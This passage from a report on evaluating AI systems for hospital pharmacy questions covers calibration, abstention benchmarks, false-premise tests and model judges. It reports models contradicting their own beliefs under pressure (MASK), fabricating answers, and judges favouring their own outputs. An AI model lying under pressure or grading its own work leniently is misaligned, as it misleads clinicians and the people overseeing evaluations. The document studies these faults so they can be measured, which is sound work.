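| B | 80% | 20 | 17 (85%) |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share correct, with each group weighted by its number of answers. A's error is (60/75) × 15 + (15/75) × 20, or 16 percentage points, and B's is about 3.

The Brier score works answer by answer. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average of

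(c − y)²

and lower is better. A wrong answer stated with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, and one stated with 60% adds 0.36. A system minimises its expected score by stating its true chance of being right. In the invented test, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.09.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose A had stated 76% with every answer. Its calibration error would be zero, because it was right 76% of the time, but the percentages would no longer help a pharmacist decide which answers to check. Its Brier score would be 0.18, still twice as high as B's. A's actual Brier score of 0.20 is slightly worse, because its overconfidence adds more error than the difference between its two confidence levels removes.

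The comparison unfairly favors B, because its figures cover only the 60 questions it answered, which were probably easier than the ones it skipped. The team should also compare the systems on the questions that both answered.

Calibration error is unreliable in small samples. Evaluators often sort answers into ten groups by confidence, which would leave about six of B's 60 answers in each. If a perfectly calibrated system states 90% confidence in each of six answers, it can get five right (83%) or six right (100%), but it can't get exactly 90% right. On average, chance alone will produce a gap of about 11 points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. If every group looked like this, the system would seem to have a calibration error of about 11 points.

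With 60 answers, it is better to use two or three broad confidence groups and report the number of answers in each. The team can also simulate a perfectly calibrated system with the same number of answers to see how much calibration error arises by chance. The Brier score needs no groups, but it also varies considerably with few questions.

A curve of error rate against share answered is often easier for a buyer to use. To draw it, the team ranks each system's answers from most to least confident, then calculates what the error rate would be if the system had given only the top 10%, 20% and so on. System A answers every question and has an error rate of 24%. If it gave only its 60 most confident answers, which is 80% of the questions, its error rate would fall to 20%, compared with 10% for system B, which also answers 80%.

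B's more cautious setting explains only part of its lead over A. If A abstained on its 15 least confident answers, its score at a threshold of 75% would rise from 3 to 12, still well short of B's 36.

### A purely behavioural measure

Researchers can't easily see what information a model contains, so one recent proposal relies entirely on its behavior. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions that models should mostly be unable to answer. A quarter concern invented people, places or works. The others concern events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and values blacked out in a document supplied with the question.

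The researchers combine three scores:

- Restraint, with a weight of 30%, is the share of questions on which the model abstains or hedges.
- Avoidance of false statements, with a weight of 45%, is the share on which it does not give an unqualified wrong answer.
- Calibration, with a weight of 25%, is 1 minus the calibration error on unqualified answers.

Fourteen models scored between 0.31 (GPT-4o mini) and 0.81 (Claude 5 Sonnet). The gap doesn't seem to come from an inability to read the documents. With the blacked-out values restored in 259 documents, the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right but came twelfth overall.

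Claude 4.5 Haiku showed the most restraint (0.86) but was only moderately calibrated (0.58), while GPT-5.4-mini showed little restraint (0.28) but had the second-best calibration (0.63). Rankings also varied with the kind of question. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities but first on blacked-out values, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities and eleventh on blacked-out values. A hospital whose system looks up documents should therefore test whether the system reports that a leaflet contains no dose, even if the hospital already knows that the system rejects made-up medicines.

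The combined score is less suitable for purchasing decisions. Apart from calibration, the weights give an abstention 0.75 points, a correct answer 0.45 and a wrong answer nothing, so a model would score higher by abstaining even when it was certain of its answer. That may be acceptable for questions about invented people, which have no correct answer. But the models answered 24% of the obscure questions correctly, and the formula gave them less credit for those answers than it would have given for abstaining.

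Measuring calibration doesn't stop a system from scoring well by declining almost every question. A system that declined 2,999 questions and answered one correctly with 100% confidence would score almost exactly 1. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always holds back gets full marks on their first two scores, and they recommend testing usefulness as well. They have matching answerable questions only for the blacked-out documents. In 96% of those pairs, the models held back when the value was missing and gave it correctly when it was present.

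The automatic grading is another weak point. Two people who independently labelled 560 answers as abstentions, hedges, correct or wrong agreed closely (0.91 out of 1), but the automatic grader's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41. It was particularly bad at recognising hedges and understated the models' restraint by about 14 points. The ranking is more reliable than the scores. With the human labels, the same four Claude models stayed on top, though in a different order, and no model moved more than three places. The models were tested with reasoning switched off, which excluded some newer ones from the ranking.

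For the hospital, the proposal is a good source of question types and separate scores, but its overall score would favour whichever system pharmacists found least useful.

### Admitting ignorance is not the same as not lying

A system can be honest in one sense and fail badly in another. For example, a system that relies on the previous edition of M's product information might always give 40 mg. Its answers are consistent, but they don't disclose that the information may be out of date. Another system might give 20 mg when asked neutrally but 40 mg when its instructions tell it to help use up a stock of 40 mg tablets. It has no missing information to disclose, but its second answer contradicts its first.

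MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of lying under pressure, targets this second fault. Scale Labs' *MASK* page describes the procedure for its private set of 500 cases. In most of them, evaluators first establish what the model believes by asking a direct question three times, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the replies agree, they ask two related questions to test the belief. They then give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something else. In 27% of the cases, the prompt itself supplies the fact, so there is no belief to establish.

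A model judge compares the tested model's belief with the statement it made under pressure. If they differ, the response counts as a lie. The published honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive replies and cases where the tested model has no stable belief both raise it. Across models, these two outcomes make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses.

That rule matters when the goal is to learn whether a system admits ignorance. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays would count as the absence of a belief and would improve its honesty score, even though every date was made up. A model that contradicts its belief in 20 cases out of 100, sticks to it in 50, and is evasive or has no belief in 30 would score 80%, even though it lied in 20 of the 70 cases where a comparison was possible, or 29%.

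Even so, the scores vary widely. Among models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scored 95%, and o3 mini on its high setting scored 47%. These models are old now, but the spread suggests that resistance to pressure is worth testing separately, which the invented pharmacy test doesn't do. If the hospital or the vendor plans to give the system instructions that could conflict with accurate advice, such as to promote a preferred brand, the team should add some questions under those instructions and compare the answers with those given under neutral instructions.

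### How the test itself can change the score

An honesty score also depends on which answers the test allows. Bronder investigated this with a text adventure in which a model, GLM-5.2, explored a set of sites and eventually had to declare its quest complete or unreachable. The game's software recorded the true state of the quest. The model made one of these two claims in 38 of 40 runs, ten on each of four versions of the game. Bronder then allowed a third verdict, "incomplete". On the same four versions, the model made one of the two strong claims in 7 of 40 runs and chose "incomplete" in 28.

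The earlier runs alone might have suggested that GLM-5.2 was overconfident. The later runs don't prove that it was well calibrated either, because "incomplete" was a safe answer that the game never marked as wrong.

Telling the model how the game worked had a similar effect. In one set of games, 18 of 59 runs ended in a false verdict. After Bronder added a sentence explaining what completed the quest and that declaring it complete was not enough, none of 58 runs ended in a false verdict. Part of the drop came from the model reaching a verdict less often (10 runs instead of 43). Among the runs that reached a verdict, false ones still fell from 18 of 43 to 0 of 10, a large change, but based on few cases.

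Chance also affected the results. In the two-verdict version, ten identical runs gave a clearly dominant result in only one of the four games. The software that interpreted the model's messages sometimes misread them. For example, it recorded a final verdict of "complete" with 75% confidence when the model wrote "But I do not halt yet".

The experiments tested one model in one invented world, and the comparison of two and three verdicts used runs made at different times. An AI system also did the analyses and wrote much of the paper. The effect sizes probably won't carry over to questions about medicines, but the checks Bronder recommends are easy enough to use anyway. Evaluators should make sure the answer format allows a weaker claim, run a version that discloses how they define success, count how many runs reach an answer, and repeat each setting at least ten times.

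Missing or incomplete answers can distort a ranking as much as the wording does. In Şenol and colleagues' study, the provider cut off a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers mid-sentence but reported them as delivered successfully. The model ranked anywhere from sixth to fifteenth depending on how the researchers treated the fragments, so they left it out of the ranking.

The hospital could apply these checks to A's most striking result, that it never abstained on the 75 answerable questions. If the test told both systems to reply with a dose and a citation, A may simply have followed the format. The team could repeat a sample of practice questions with an added sentence saying that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. If A then abstained mainly on questions it had been getting wrong, the hospital could add that sentence to A's instructions before deployment, and it should retest A with the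 sentence before rejecting it.

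## Questions that rest on a false premise

The scoring rules so far are mostly designed for questions with sound premises. But a pharmacist's question can contain a mistake, such as an outdated dose limit, and a system that simply answers the question leaves the mistake uncorrected. The invented test has 25 such questions, each with a matching control.

### Five kinds of false premise

The table shows five kinds of false premise that a hospital team should cover, with invented examples about medicine M. Each control question changes only the premise.

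| Kind | False-premise question | What is false | True premise in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent entity | How should the ward store M syrup? | M comes only as tablets | M tablets |
| False attribution | Which monthly blood test does M's product information recommend? | The advice comes from the hospital's guideline | The hospital's guideline recommends it |
| Outdated fact | The limit for M at 70 is 40 mg a day, so can I give that as two equal doses? | The limit is now 20 mg | The limit is 20 mg |
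| Wrong cause | M causes bruising by thinning the skin, so will a skin cream help? | M slows clotting | M slows clotting |
| Missing information presented as known | How much does antibiotic N raise the risk of bleeding with M? | Two small studies disagree on whether it does | Medicine P, whose effect is known |

The last kind of question in the table assumes that N raises the risk and is only about how much. An unsettled question would be whether M is safe with N, without that assumption.

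A system may handle one kind of false premise well and another badly. For *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues wrote 300 false premises in seven categories and placed them inside larger tasks. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, went along with 68% of the premises about product versions that don't exist, but only 28% of those that credited something to the wrong person or source. The pharmacists could write five questions of each kind. Five are too few to compare the kinds, but using equal numbers keeps any one kind from dominating the result.

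### Writing a question and its control

The best starting point for a question with a false premise is a real mistake. Incident reports and the record of questions from wards contain examples, and every change in the product information creates another because some staff will keep using the old figure.

The writer then treats the mistake as given and asks about something else. "Is the limit for M at 70 really 40 mg?" prompts the system to check the figure, while "Can I give the 40 mg as two doses?" does not. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts and worded the falsehood matching each fact in five ways. The model made 18 errors when the question took the falsehood for granted, and between one and four with each of the other wordings. It answered all 20 control questions correctly.

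Each question should contain only one mistake, since a system might catch one of two and miss the other. Two pharmacists should confirm from current sources that the premise is false and write down exactly what is wrong with it. Graders can then check for a specific correction instead of spotting the error themselves. Chen and colleagues gave their model judge a description of the error in every premise. In 93.5% of 200 sampled replies, the judge agreed with human graders on whether the tested model had corrected the error.

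Finally, the writer changes the premise to a true one and keeps everything else the same, including the length and tone. If only the false-premise questions began with "Since", a system could learn to object to any question that begins with that word.

### Invented premises and real ones

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers used real questions because they expected invented ones to differ from those people ask. Two annotators compared each question with its most popular reply, and a third settled disagreements. About a quarter of the questions contained a false premise. For example, one person asked how power plants store current, and the reply explained that power plants don't store it.

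Real premises can be hard to judge. People who had to identify the false ones without seeing the popular reply scored 71 out of 100, compared with 85 for people who saw it. Yu and colleagues examined 44 of the errors made without the reply. About a third came from ambiguity, and almost a quarter from websites that contradicted each other. In others, people disagreed about whether the mistake was important enough to correct. A hospital that takes premises from its own records will probably have to discard some for the same reasons.

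The share of questions with a false premise also depends on the definition. Yu and colleagues note that another team working with the same forum found only 10%, because it did not count premises that the reply rejected in part. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test for health questions in *MedRedFlag*. They had GPT-5 search 33,090 Reddit exchanges between patients and doctors for cases where the doctor corrected an assumption and answered a different question from the one asked. They kept 1,103, or about 3%. A physician checked 60 of the exchanges that the search had rejected and found one that it should have caught. At that rate, the search would have missed about 500 cases, although a single case is weak evidence.

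Invented questions are weak in a different way, because their style can reveal which ones are unsound. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) demonstrated this with SelfAware, an older benchmark that takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. A simple program that used only which words each question contained separated the two groups with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On CREPE, where all the questions come from one forum, the same method scored only 0.59.

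The pharmacists can combine the two approaches by taking the mistakes from hospital records and writing the questions and controls themselves. Someone who doesn't know the answers should then try to tell the false-premise questions from the controls by style alone. If that person does much better than chance, the questions need rewriting.

### A graded score

Replies to a false-premise question vary too much to be graded pass or fail. The table shows a four-point scale applied to the invented question about giving 40 mg of M as two doses. The example assumes that the product information allows the daily dose to be split.

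| Grade | What the system does | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accepts the premise | "Yes, give 20 mg twice a day" |
| 1 | Notices the problem but answers within the premise | "The limit may be lower at 70. For 40 mg, give 20 mg twice a day" |
| 2 | Corrects the premise | "The limit at 70 is 20 mg, not 40 mg" |
| 3 | Corrects it and answers the underlying need | "The limit at 70 is 20 mg, not 40 mg. You can give 10 mg twice a day" |

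Grade 1 replies are common in medicine. Sambara and colleagues asked five models 100 of their questions and scored each reply separately on whether it addressed a false assumption and whether it went along with one. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how to remove a splinter from a red toe, but she needs urgent medical care. Any instructions for removing the splinter counted as going along with her assumption, even if the reply also told her to see a doctor.

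| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Went along with one | Did both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 73 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 60 | 38 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72 | 80 | 52 |
| MedGemma-27b | 71 | 74 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 74 | 24 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. GPT-5 corrected the false premise in 88 of its 100 replies and met the other criterion in 73, so at least 61 replies did both. A test that checked only for a correction would have given GPT-5 88%.

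Telling the models in advance which assumptions were false reduced the problem, but GPT-5 still went along with 60 of the 100, and Claude with 33. Physicians looked at ten replies in which GPT-5 had addressed the false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. The scoring is strict, since a worried patient might well follow the advice to see a doctor and ignore the rest of the reply. Newer models may do better.

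Grade 3 is also difficult because the system has to work out what the person is trying to achieve. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 requests based on misconceptions. In one, a baker whose icing keeps sliding off asks how to thicken it, but the real problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. Models scored between 0.75 and 0.92 for dealing with the literal request, but only 0.33 to 0.71 for the underlying need. Most of the requests are synthetic, and many of the rest concern programming, so these figures are only a rough guide to medicine.

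Graders should record two kinds of reply separately because neither fits the scale. The first is "I don't know", which neither accepts nor corrects the premise. The second gives the right dose without mentioning that the pharmacist had it wrong, which Chen and colleagues call a weak correction. It protects this patient, but the pharmacist may not notice the difference and may use the old limit again.

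Reporting the share of replies at each grade is clearer than reporting the average grade, which can mislead. A system that gets grade 0 half the time and grade 3 half the time averages 1.5, and so does one that splits its replies evenly between grades 1 and 2. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with a five-point scale. Its misleading rate is the share of replies at the two lowest levels, and its correction rate is the share at the two highest.

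### Noticing the error and getting the answer right

A study of news chatbots shows that a system can be good at one of these two abilities and poor at the other. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February 2026. The questions came from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right.

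The researchers also altered one detail in questions from the US and Canada service over four days, for example by inserting a wrong attribution or an invented fact. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions now scored between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), gives these results:

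| Model | Flagged the false premise | Gave the right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

GPT-5 had the lowest accuracy, 19%, on the questions altered to include a false premise. Grok's search often found the correct facts even when Grok hadn't noticed the error. Gemini must have flagged the premise and still answered wrong on at least 25% of the questions. The multiple-choice format may explain some of this, because a model that spots an error still has to pick an option. In a check on one day's unaltered questions, accuracy fell by about 16 points when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

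### Why control questions are essential

A high correction rate means little if the system also objects to sound questions. Wagner tested this in a pre-registered pilot with 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt included an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, the model challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case, its response stated that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

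Qwen2.5-7B did even worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction made both models object more often but did not help them distinguish false premises from sound ones.

If a quarter of all questions contained a false premise, as in CREPE, about 70% of Llama's challenges would be mistaken. Some of the others would be unhelpful because they would object to the false premise without correcting it properly. An automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of the false-premise questions Llama was asked, though it probably missed some good corrections that used different words.

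Other studies have found far fewer false challenges. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, identical except for the premise. The models detected 49% of the false premises and wrongly criticised 0.55% of the sound requests. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which tests models on conversations about images, the models wrongly corrected about 1% of sound turns. The models in Wagner's pilot were small, and the instruction encouraged them to object, so his rates may not apply to larger systems. But a vendor could add a similar instruction to its product without telling the hospital, which could then detect the resulting false challenges only by using control questions.

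*RPCBench* also has a useful score for pairs. A model passes a pair only if it challenges the false premise and accepts the true one, so a model that always objects scores zero, as does one that never objects. The 11 models passed 49% of the pairs.

Control questions can vary in how closely they match the false-premise questions. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device model Apple offers to app developers. On 110 false-premise questions, the model confidently made up an answer 69.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.0% to 77.3%). Three other small models did so between 7% and 26% of the time. Apple's model refused one of 150 answerable control questions (0.7%).

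The controls show that the model was not generally reluctant to answer. However, the paper describes them only as answerable questions, not as matched versions of the false-premise ones, so they are a weaker test of whether the model disputes true premises. The same model refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text, so a low refusal rate on one task may not carry over to another. The grading relied on fixed text patterns, so it may have missed objections with unusual wording.

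### Why confidence does not reveal a false premise

Wagner's main experiment suggests that the hospital could not catch false-premise questions by withholding low-confidence answers. He gave five models 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE and measured the probability each model assigned to the words of its own answer. He then calculated how often a randomly chosen sound question would get a more confident answer than a randomly chosen false-premise one. The result was between 49% and 58% across the five models, where guessing would give 50%. Training a program to use the confidence data did not help much.

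This is because this kind of confidence mostly reflects whether the model has found a plausible answer, not whether the question's premise is true. A model can explain how power plants store current as easily as it can explain how they generate it. On SelfAware's answerable questions, programs trained on the same confidence data were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring from 0.64 to 0.84. A system can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still miss false premises.

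Asking the models directly whether a premise was sound worked slightly better for four of them (0.64 to 0.67), but the fifth did worse than chance. Programs that read the models' internal activity reached 0.69 to 0.73. When Wagner used such a program to decide which questions got the premise-checking instruction, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and only 14% of the sound ones. This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which hospitals normally don't have. All five models were small, so larger ones may assess premises more accurately.

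### When the task discourages correction

A system that corrects a false premise in a plain question may accept the same premise when it appears in a routine task. Chen and colleagues tested each of their 300 premises alone and then in up to ten versions of a larger task. These versions combined details about the user, a required format or length, and phrases that discouraged extra comment, such as "no disclaimers needed".

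GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the false premises when they appeared alone, but only 10% when they appeared in larger tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus corrected 99% and 80%. Across eight models, between 19% and 90% of the premises that a model had corrected when they appeared alone went uncorrected inside a task. The models evidently had the information needed to correct these premises, because they had used it in the simpler test.

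These rates overstate how often a model would accept a false premise in a single request, because a premise counted as accepted if the model accepted it in any of the ten versions. If a model had an independent 20% chance of accepting the premise in each version, it would accept 89% of premises at least once. In another experiment, the researchers counted results for each type of request separately. Models fully accepted 4% to 60% of premises in the complete task, compared with 0% to 5% when the premise appeared alone.

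Even a word limit can affect how often a model accepts a false premise. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 15% of the false premises with no limit, 29% with a limit of 50 words and 40% with a limit of 3,000. Perhaps any instruction about length makes the model more likely to produce the requested text instead of challenging the premise, since lack of space can't explain the increase at 3,000 words.

Requesting short answers in the invented pharmacy test may discourage corrections as well as abstentions. When the team checks the format on practice questions, it could also add phrases that busy staff use, such as "just the dose, please". If the correction rate changes a lot, the main test should use whichever format pharmacists will use at work.

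### Systems A and B

In the invented test, a reply passes a false-premise question if it corrects the premise, which means grade 2 or 3.

| Invented result | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected false premises | 10 of 25 (40%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Falsely challenged controls | 1 of 25 (4%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |

B corrects twice as many false premises but also disputes more true ones. With only 25 controls, the difference between one wrongly disputed premise and three could easily be chance. Small sets are not unusual. The preregistered study of lawyers' research tools, for example, had only 22 false-premise questions.

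The false challenges are already counted as wrong answers on the 75 questions with known answers. They account for one of A's 18 errors and three of B's six. The team should report them separately because they need a different remedy from other errors, but should not deduct points for them twice.

Scoring by pairs gives B a clear lead. B passes between 17 and 20 of the 25 pairs, and A passes 9 or 10. The exact counts depend on how many of the false challenges fall in pairs where the system also corrected the false premise.

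### From a difficult test to ordinary use

Testing the same premise in matched questions can show that a weakness exists and what triggers it. Chen and colleagues point out that, for this purpose, the premises don't have to resemble common mistakes. But matched questions, like other questions chosen to make systems fail, cannot show how often a system will fail in ordinary use, because that depends on how often people start from a false premise and how they word their questions.

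The choice between A and B could depend on how often real questions contain false premises. In the test, half of the 50 paired questions have a false premise, and A mishandles 16 of the 50 while B mishandles 8. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 real questions state a premise, and that 20 of those premises are false. If the test rates carried over, A would leave 12 false premises uncorrected and dispute about 3 true ones, while B would leave 4 uncorrected and dispute about 10. Their totals would be almost equal, at about 15 and 14.

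If p is the share of stated premises that are false, B makes fewer of these mistakes in total when

0.40p > 0.08(1 − p)

which means when p is more than one in six. Below that, its extra false challenges outnumber the extra false premises it corrects. If the hospital decides that accepting a false premise is five times as harmful as disputing a true one, B does better whenever more than one premise in 26 is false. False challenges can also be dangerous, though. If B wrongly denies that the limit for M falls after 65, a pharmacist who had it right may give twice the permitted dose.

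Selection can also distort comparisons with people. MedRedFlag includes a question only if a doctor appeared to correct an assumption in it, so doctors would get almost full marks by design. Yerukola and colleagues found that human replies identified the misconception in 79% to 90% of cases, against at most 63% for models. But they collected their real programming questions by searching for discussions in which somebody had already pointed out this kind of misunderstanding. Because of this selection, neither benchmark can measure how often people miss a false premise.

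To estimate how often its own questions rest on a false premise, the hospital could have two pharmacists read several hundred logged questions, mark every stated premise and check whether it was true. The count should include questions that staff answered without comment, because those may contain false premises that everyone missed.

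## Grading by experts and by models

Either experts or a model can apply these scoring rules to the answers. In the invented test, systems A and B give 240 answers between them. If a pharmacist takes five minutes per answer, grading them all twice takes 40 hours. Checking each claim separately takes longer, since eight claims per answer would mean 1,920 claims to check. A model judge can do the work in minutes, but it makes mistakes, and some of them favour one system over the other.

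### The grading guide and the graders

A written guide lets two graders apply the scoring rules in the same way. Most of it should deal with borderline cases, because graders rarely disagree about clear ones. Two pharmacists can find those cases by separately grading 20 practice answers, then write a ruling for each disagreement. The table gives invented rulings for a question about the highest daily dose of medicine M for a 70-year-old patient, where the correct answer is 20 mg.

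| Invented answer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "At most 10 mg, morning and evening" | Correct | The doses add up to 20 mg |
| "20 mg per dose, twice a day" | Wrong | The limit is for the whole day |
| "20 mg, though many patients do well on 40 mg" | Wrong | It invites a dose above the limit |
| "Start with 5 mg" | Not attempted | It gives no maximum |

Graders shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, since a pharmacist who has heard good things about system A may give it the benefit of the doubt. If A always writes in bullet points, graders could still recognize its answers after the names are removed. The team can put all the answers in one layout, shuffle them, and afterwards ask the graders to guess which system wrote each answer in a sample. If they guess right much more than half the time, the report should disclose that result.

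As with the reference answers, two pharmacists grade each answer independently, and a third uses the guide to settle differences without knowing who gave which grade. The team should keep the original grades for measuring agreement, because agreement measured after a discussion is always close to 100%. If a ruling changes the guide during grading, the team has to regrade any earlier answers the change affects.

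### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 100 answers. Both pass 60, both fail 25, and the first grader passes 15 that the second fails, so they agree on 85%. The first grader passes 75% of the answers and the second 60%. If they graded at random at those rates, both would pass 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% and both would fail 0.25 × 0.40 = 10%, so they would still agree on 55%.

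Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the graders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, agreement corrected for chance is (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement.

The direction of the disagreements is often more useful than kappa. In this example, the first grader was more lenient in all 15 cases, so the two graders probably read one of the rules differently, and the guide needs to make that rule clearer.

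When errors are rare, kappa can be low even though agreement is high. If each grader fails five of the 100 answers but never the same ones, they agree on 90%. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. The low kappa is justified here because the graders never agreed on an error. The report should print the four counts (both pass, both fail, only the first grader fails, only the second fails) next to kappa so that readers can see how often the graders failed the same answers.

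### When experts disagree for good reason

Some disagreements remain even when the guide is clear and no grader has made a mistake. For example, if two small studies have conflicting results on whether a patient on M can take antibiotic N, pharmacists could reasonably disagree, with one advising against it and another allowing it with monitoring. Letting a third pharmacist break the tie would treat an open question as settled, which is the error that the unsettled questions are meant to detect.

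For such questions, the team can list every acceptable answer in advance and grade whether the system reported the disagreement. If the graders still differ, the report should give the split, because a majority vote records an answer as correct whether three of five experts accept it or all five do.

Majority votes can also mislead a team choosing a model judge. If three of five experts accept an answer, a judge that rejects it is marked wrong, even though two experts agree with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that the usual method of checking judges against one agreed label can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than the one a better method would select.

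### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a prompt with the question, the system's answer, the grading rules and usually the reference answer, and returns a grade. Some judges grade one answer at a time, while others check an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria or rank several answers to the same question. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), minor changes in the prompt's wording can change how strictly a judge grades. The team should therefore choose the prompt and the exact model version before grading starts and keep them unchanged.

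Models acting as judges tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Because this measure compares rankings of the same answer, a model doesn't appear more biased just because it writes better answers. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

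Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Judges probably respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. They also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that figure includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how strongly a judge favours other models in its family. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which rankings were right.

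Precise criteria don't remove model judges' bias toward their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a comma. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. On HealthBench, whose criteria are more subjective, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. The researchers had no physicians' grades for comparison, so they used the majority vote of five models, which they think makes the bias look smaller than it is.

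In tests, a vote among judges from several model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The FACTS Leaderboard also uses several judges. The hospital's simplest precaution is to find out which models underlie A and B, then choose judges from other families.

### Length, confidence and missing knowledge

Longer answers also get better grades. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, even after the researchers accounted for which model had written it. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from completeness with 50 pairs of answers in which the longer version added mostly filler. Three of the judges tended to prefer the padded version, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter one.

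Telling a judge to ignore length may not help. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) gave this instruction to four judges that compared answers with citations, and 97% to 99% of their verdicts stayed the same. Either those judges had little length bias or the instruction didn't work. The shared word limit suggested earlier is more dependable.

A bias toward confident wording matters most in a test of honesty under uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model judges marked answers down for expressing doubt. Human graders hardly did, and their accuracy was 87.0% on answers that expressed doubt and 87.3% on neutral ones. Those judges are old, but the automatic grader in Şenol and colleagues' 2026 study also struggled with hedged answers. If B writes "probably 20 mg" and A writes "20 mg", a judge with this bias would mark B down for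 its caution.

Citations can have a similar effect. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes an authority bias, in which a judge may give an answer a higher score for having references, even if they are irrelevant or invented. A judge that checks citations should therefore see the cited passage and, like a human grader, quote the words that support the claim.

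A judge also can't reliably catch errors about facts it hasn't learned. If its training data contains only the previous edition of M's product information, it may pass an answer of 40 mg. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* points out that a judge from the same family as the tested system is likely to have the same gaps, so it may give high marks to errors that both models make. The paper also reports that judges are unreliable at finding invented facts in summaries of clinical documents. Putting the reference answer in the prompt helps, but only with claims that the reference covers.

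### How closely judges match experts

How often model judges agree with experts varies a lot between tasks. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a medical study in which judges agreed with human graders on 68% to 99% of ratings, depending on the model and the safety question. In law, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested assistants on the EU's AI Act, and a human reviewer checked 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them. Fifty is a small sample, and if most of those decisions were passes, the check is weak evidence of how often the judge catches a wrong answer.

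Model judges do worse when the task requires legal reasoning. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), most model judges reached only fair agreement with a legal expert, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample of 30 documents was too small for a more precise estimate. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had models write judgments for a Polish qualifying exam. Their substantive accuracy averaged below 40%, and a model judge's grades differed substantially from those of the expert committee. The committee worried that the judgments' fluent style would fool inexperienced lawyers.

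A hospital can't assume any of these figures apply to its own judge. It has to test the judge on the hospital's own kind of question and count the two kinds of error separately.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Let T be the true share of correct answers. The judge passes most of the correct answers and, by mistake, some of the wrong ones, so the observed share of passes is

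observed = T × sensitivity + (1 − T) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for T gives

T = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

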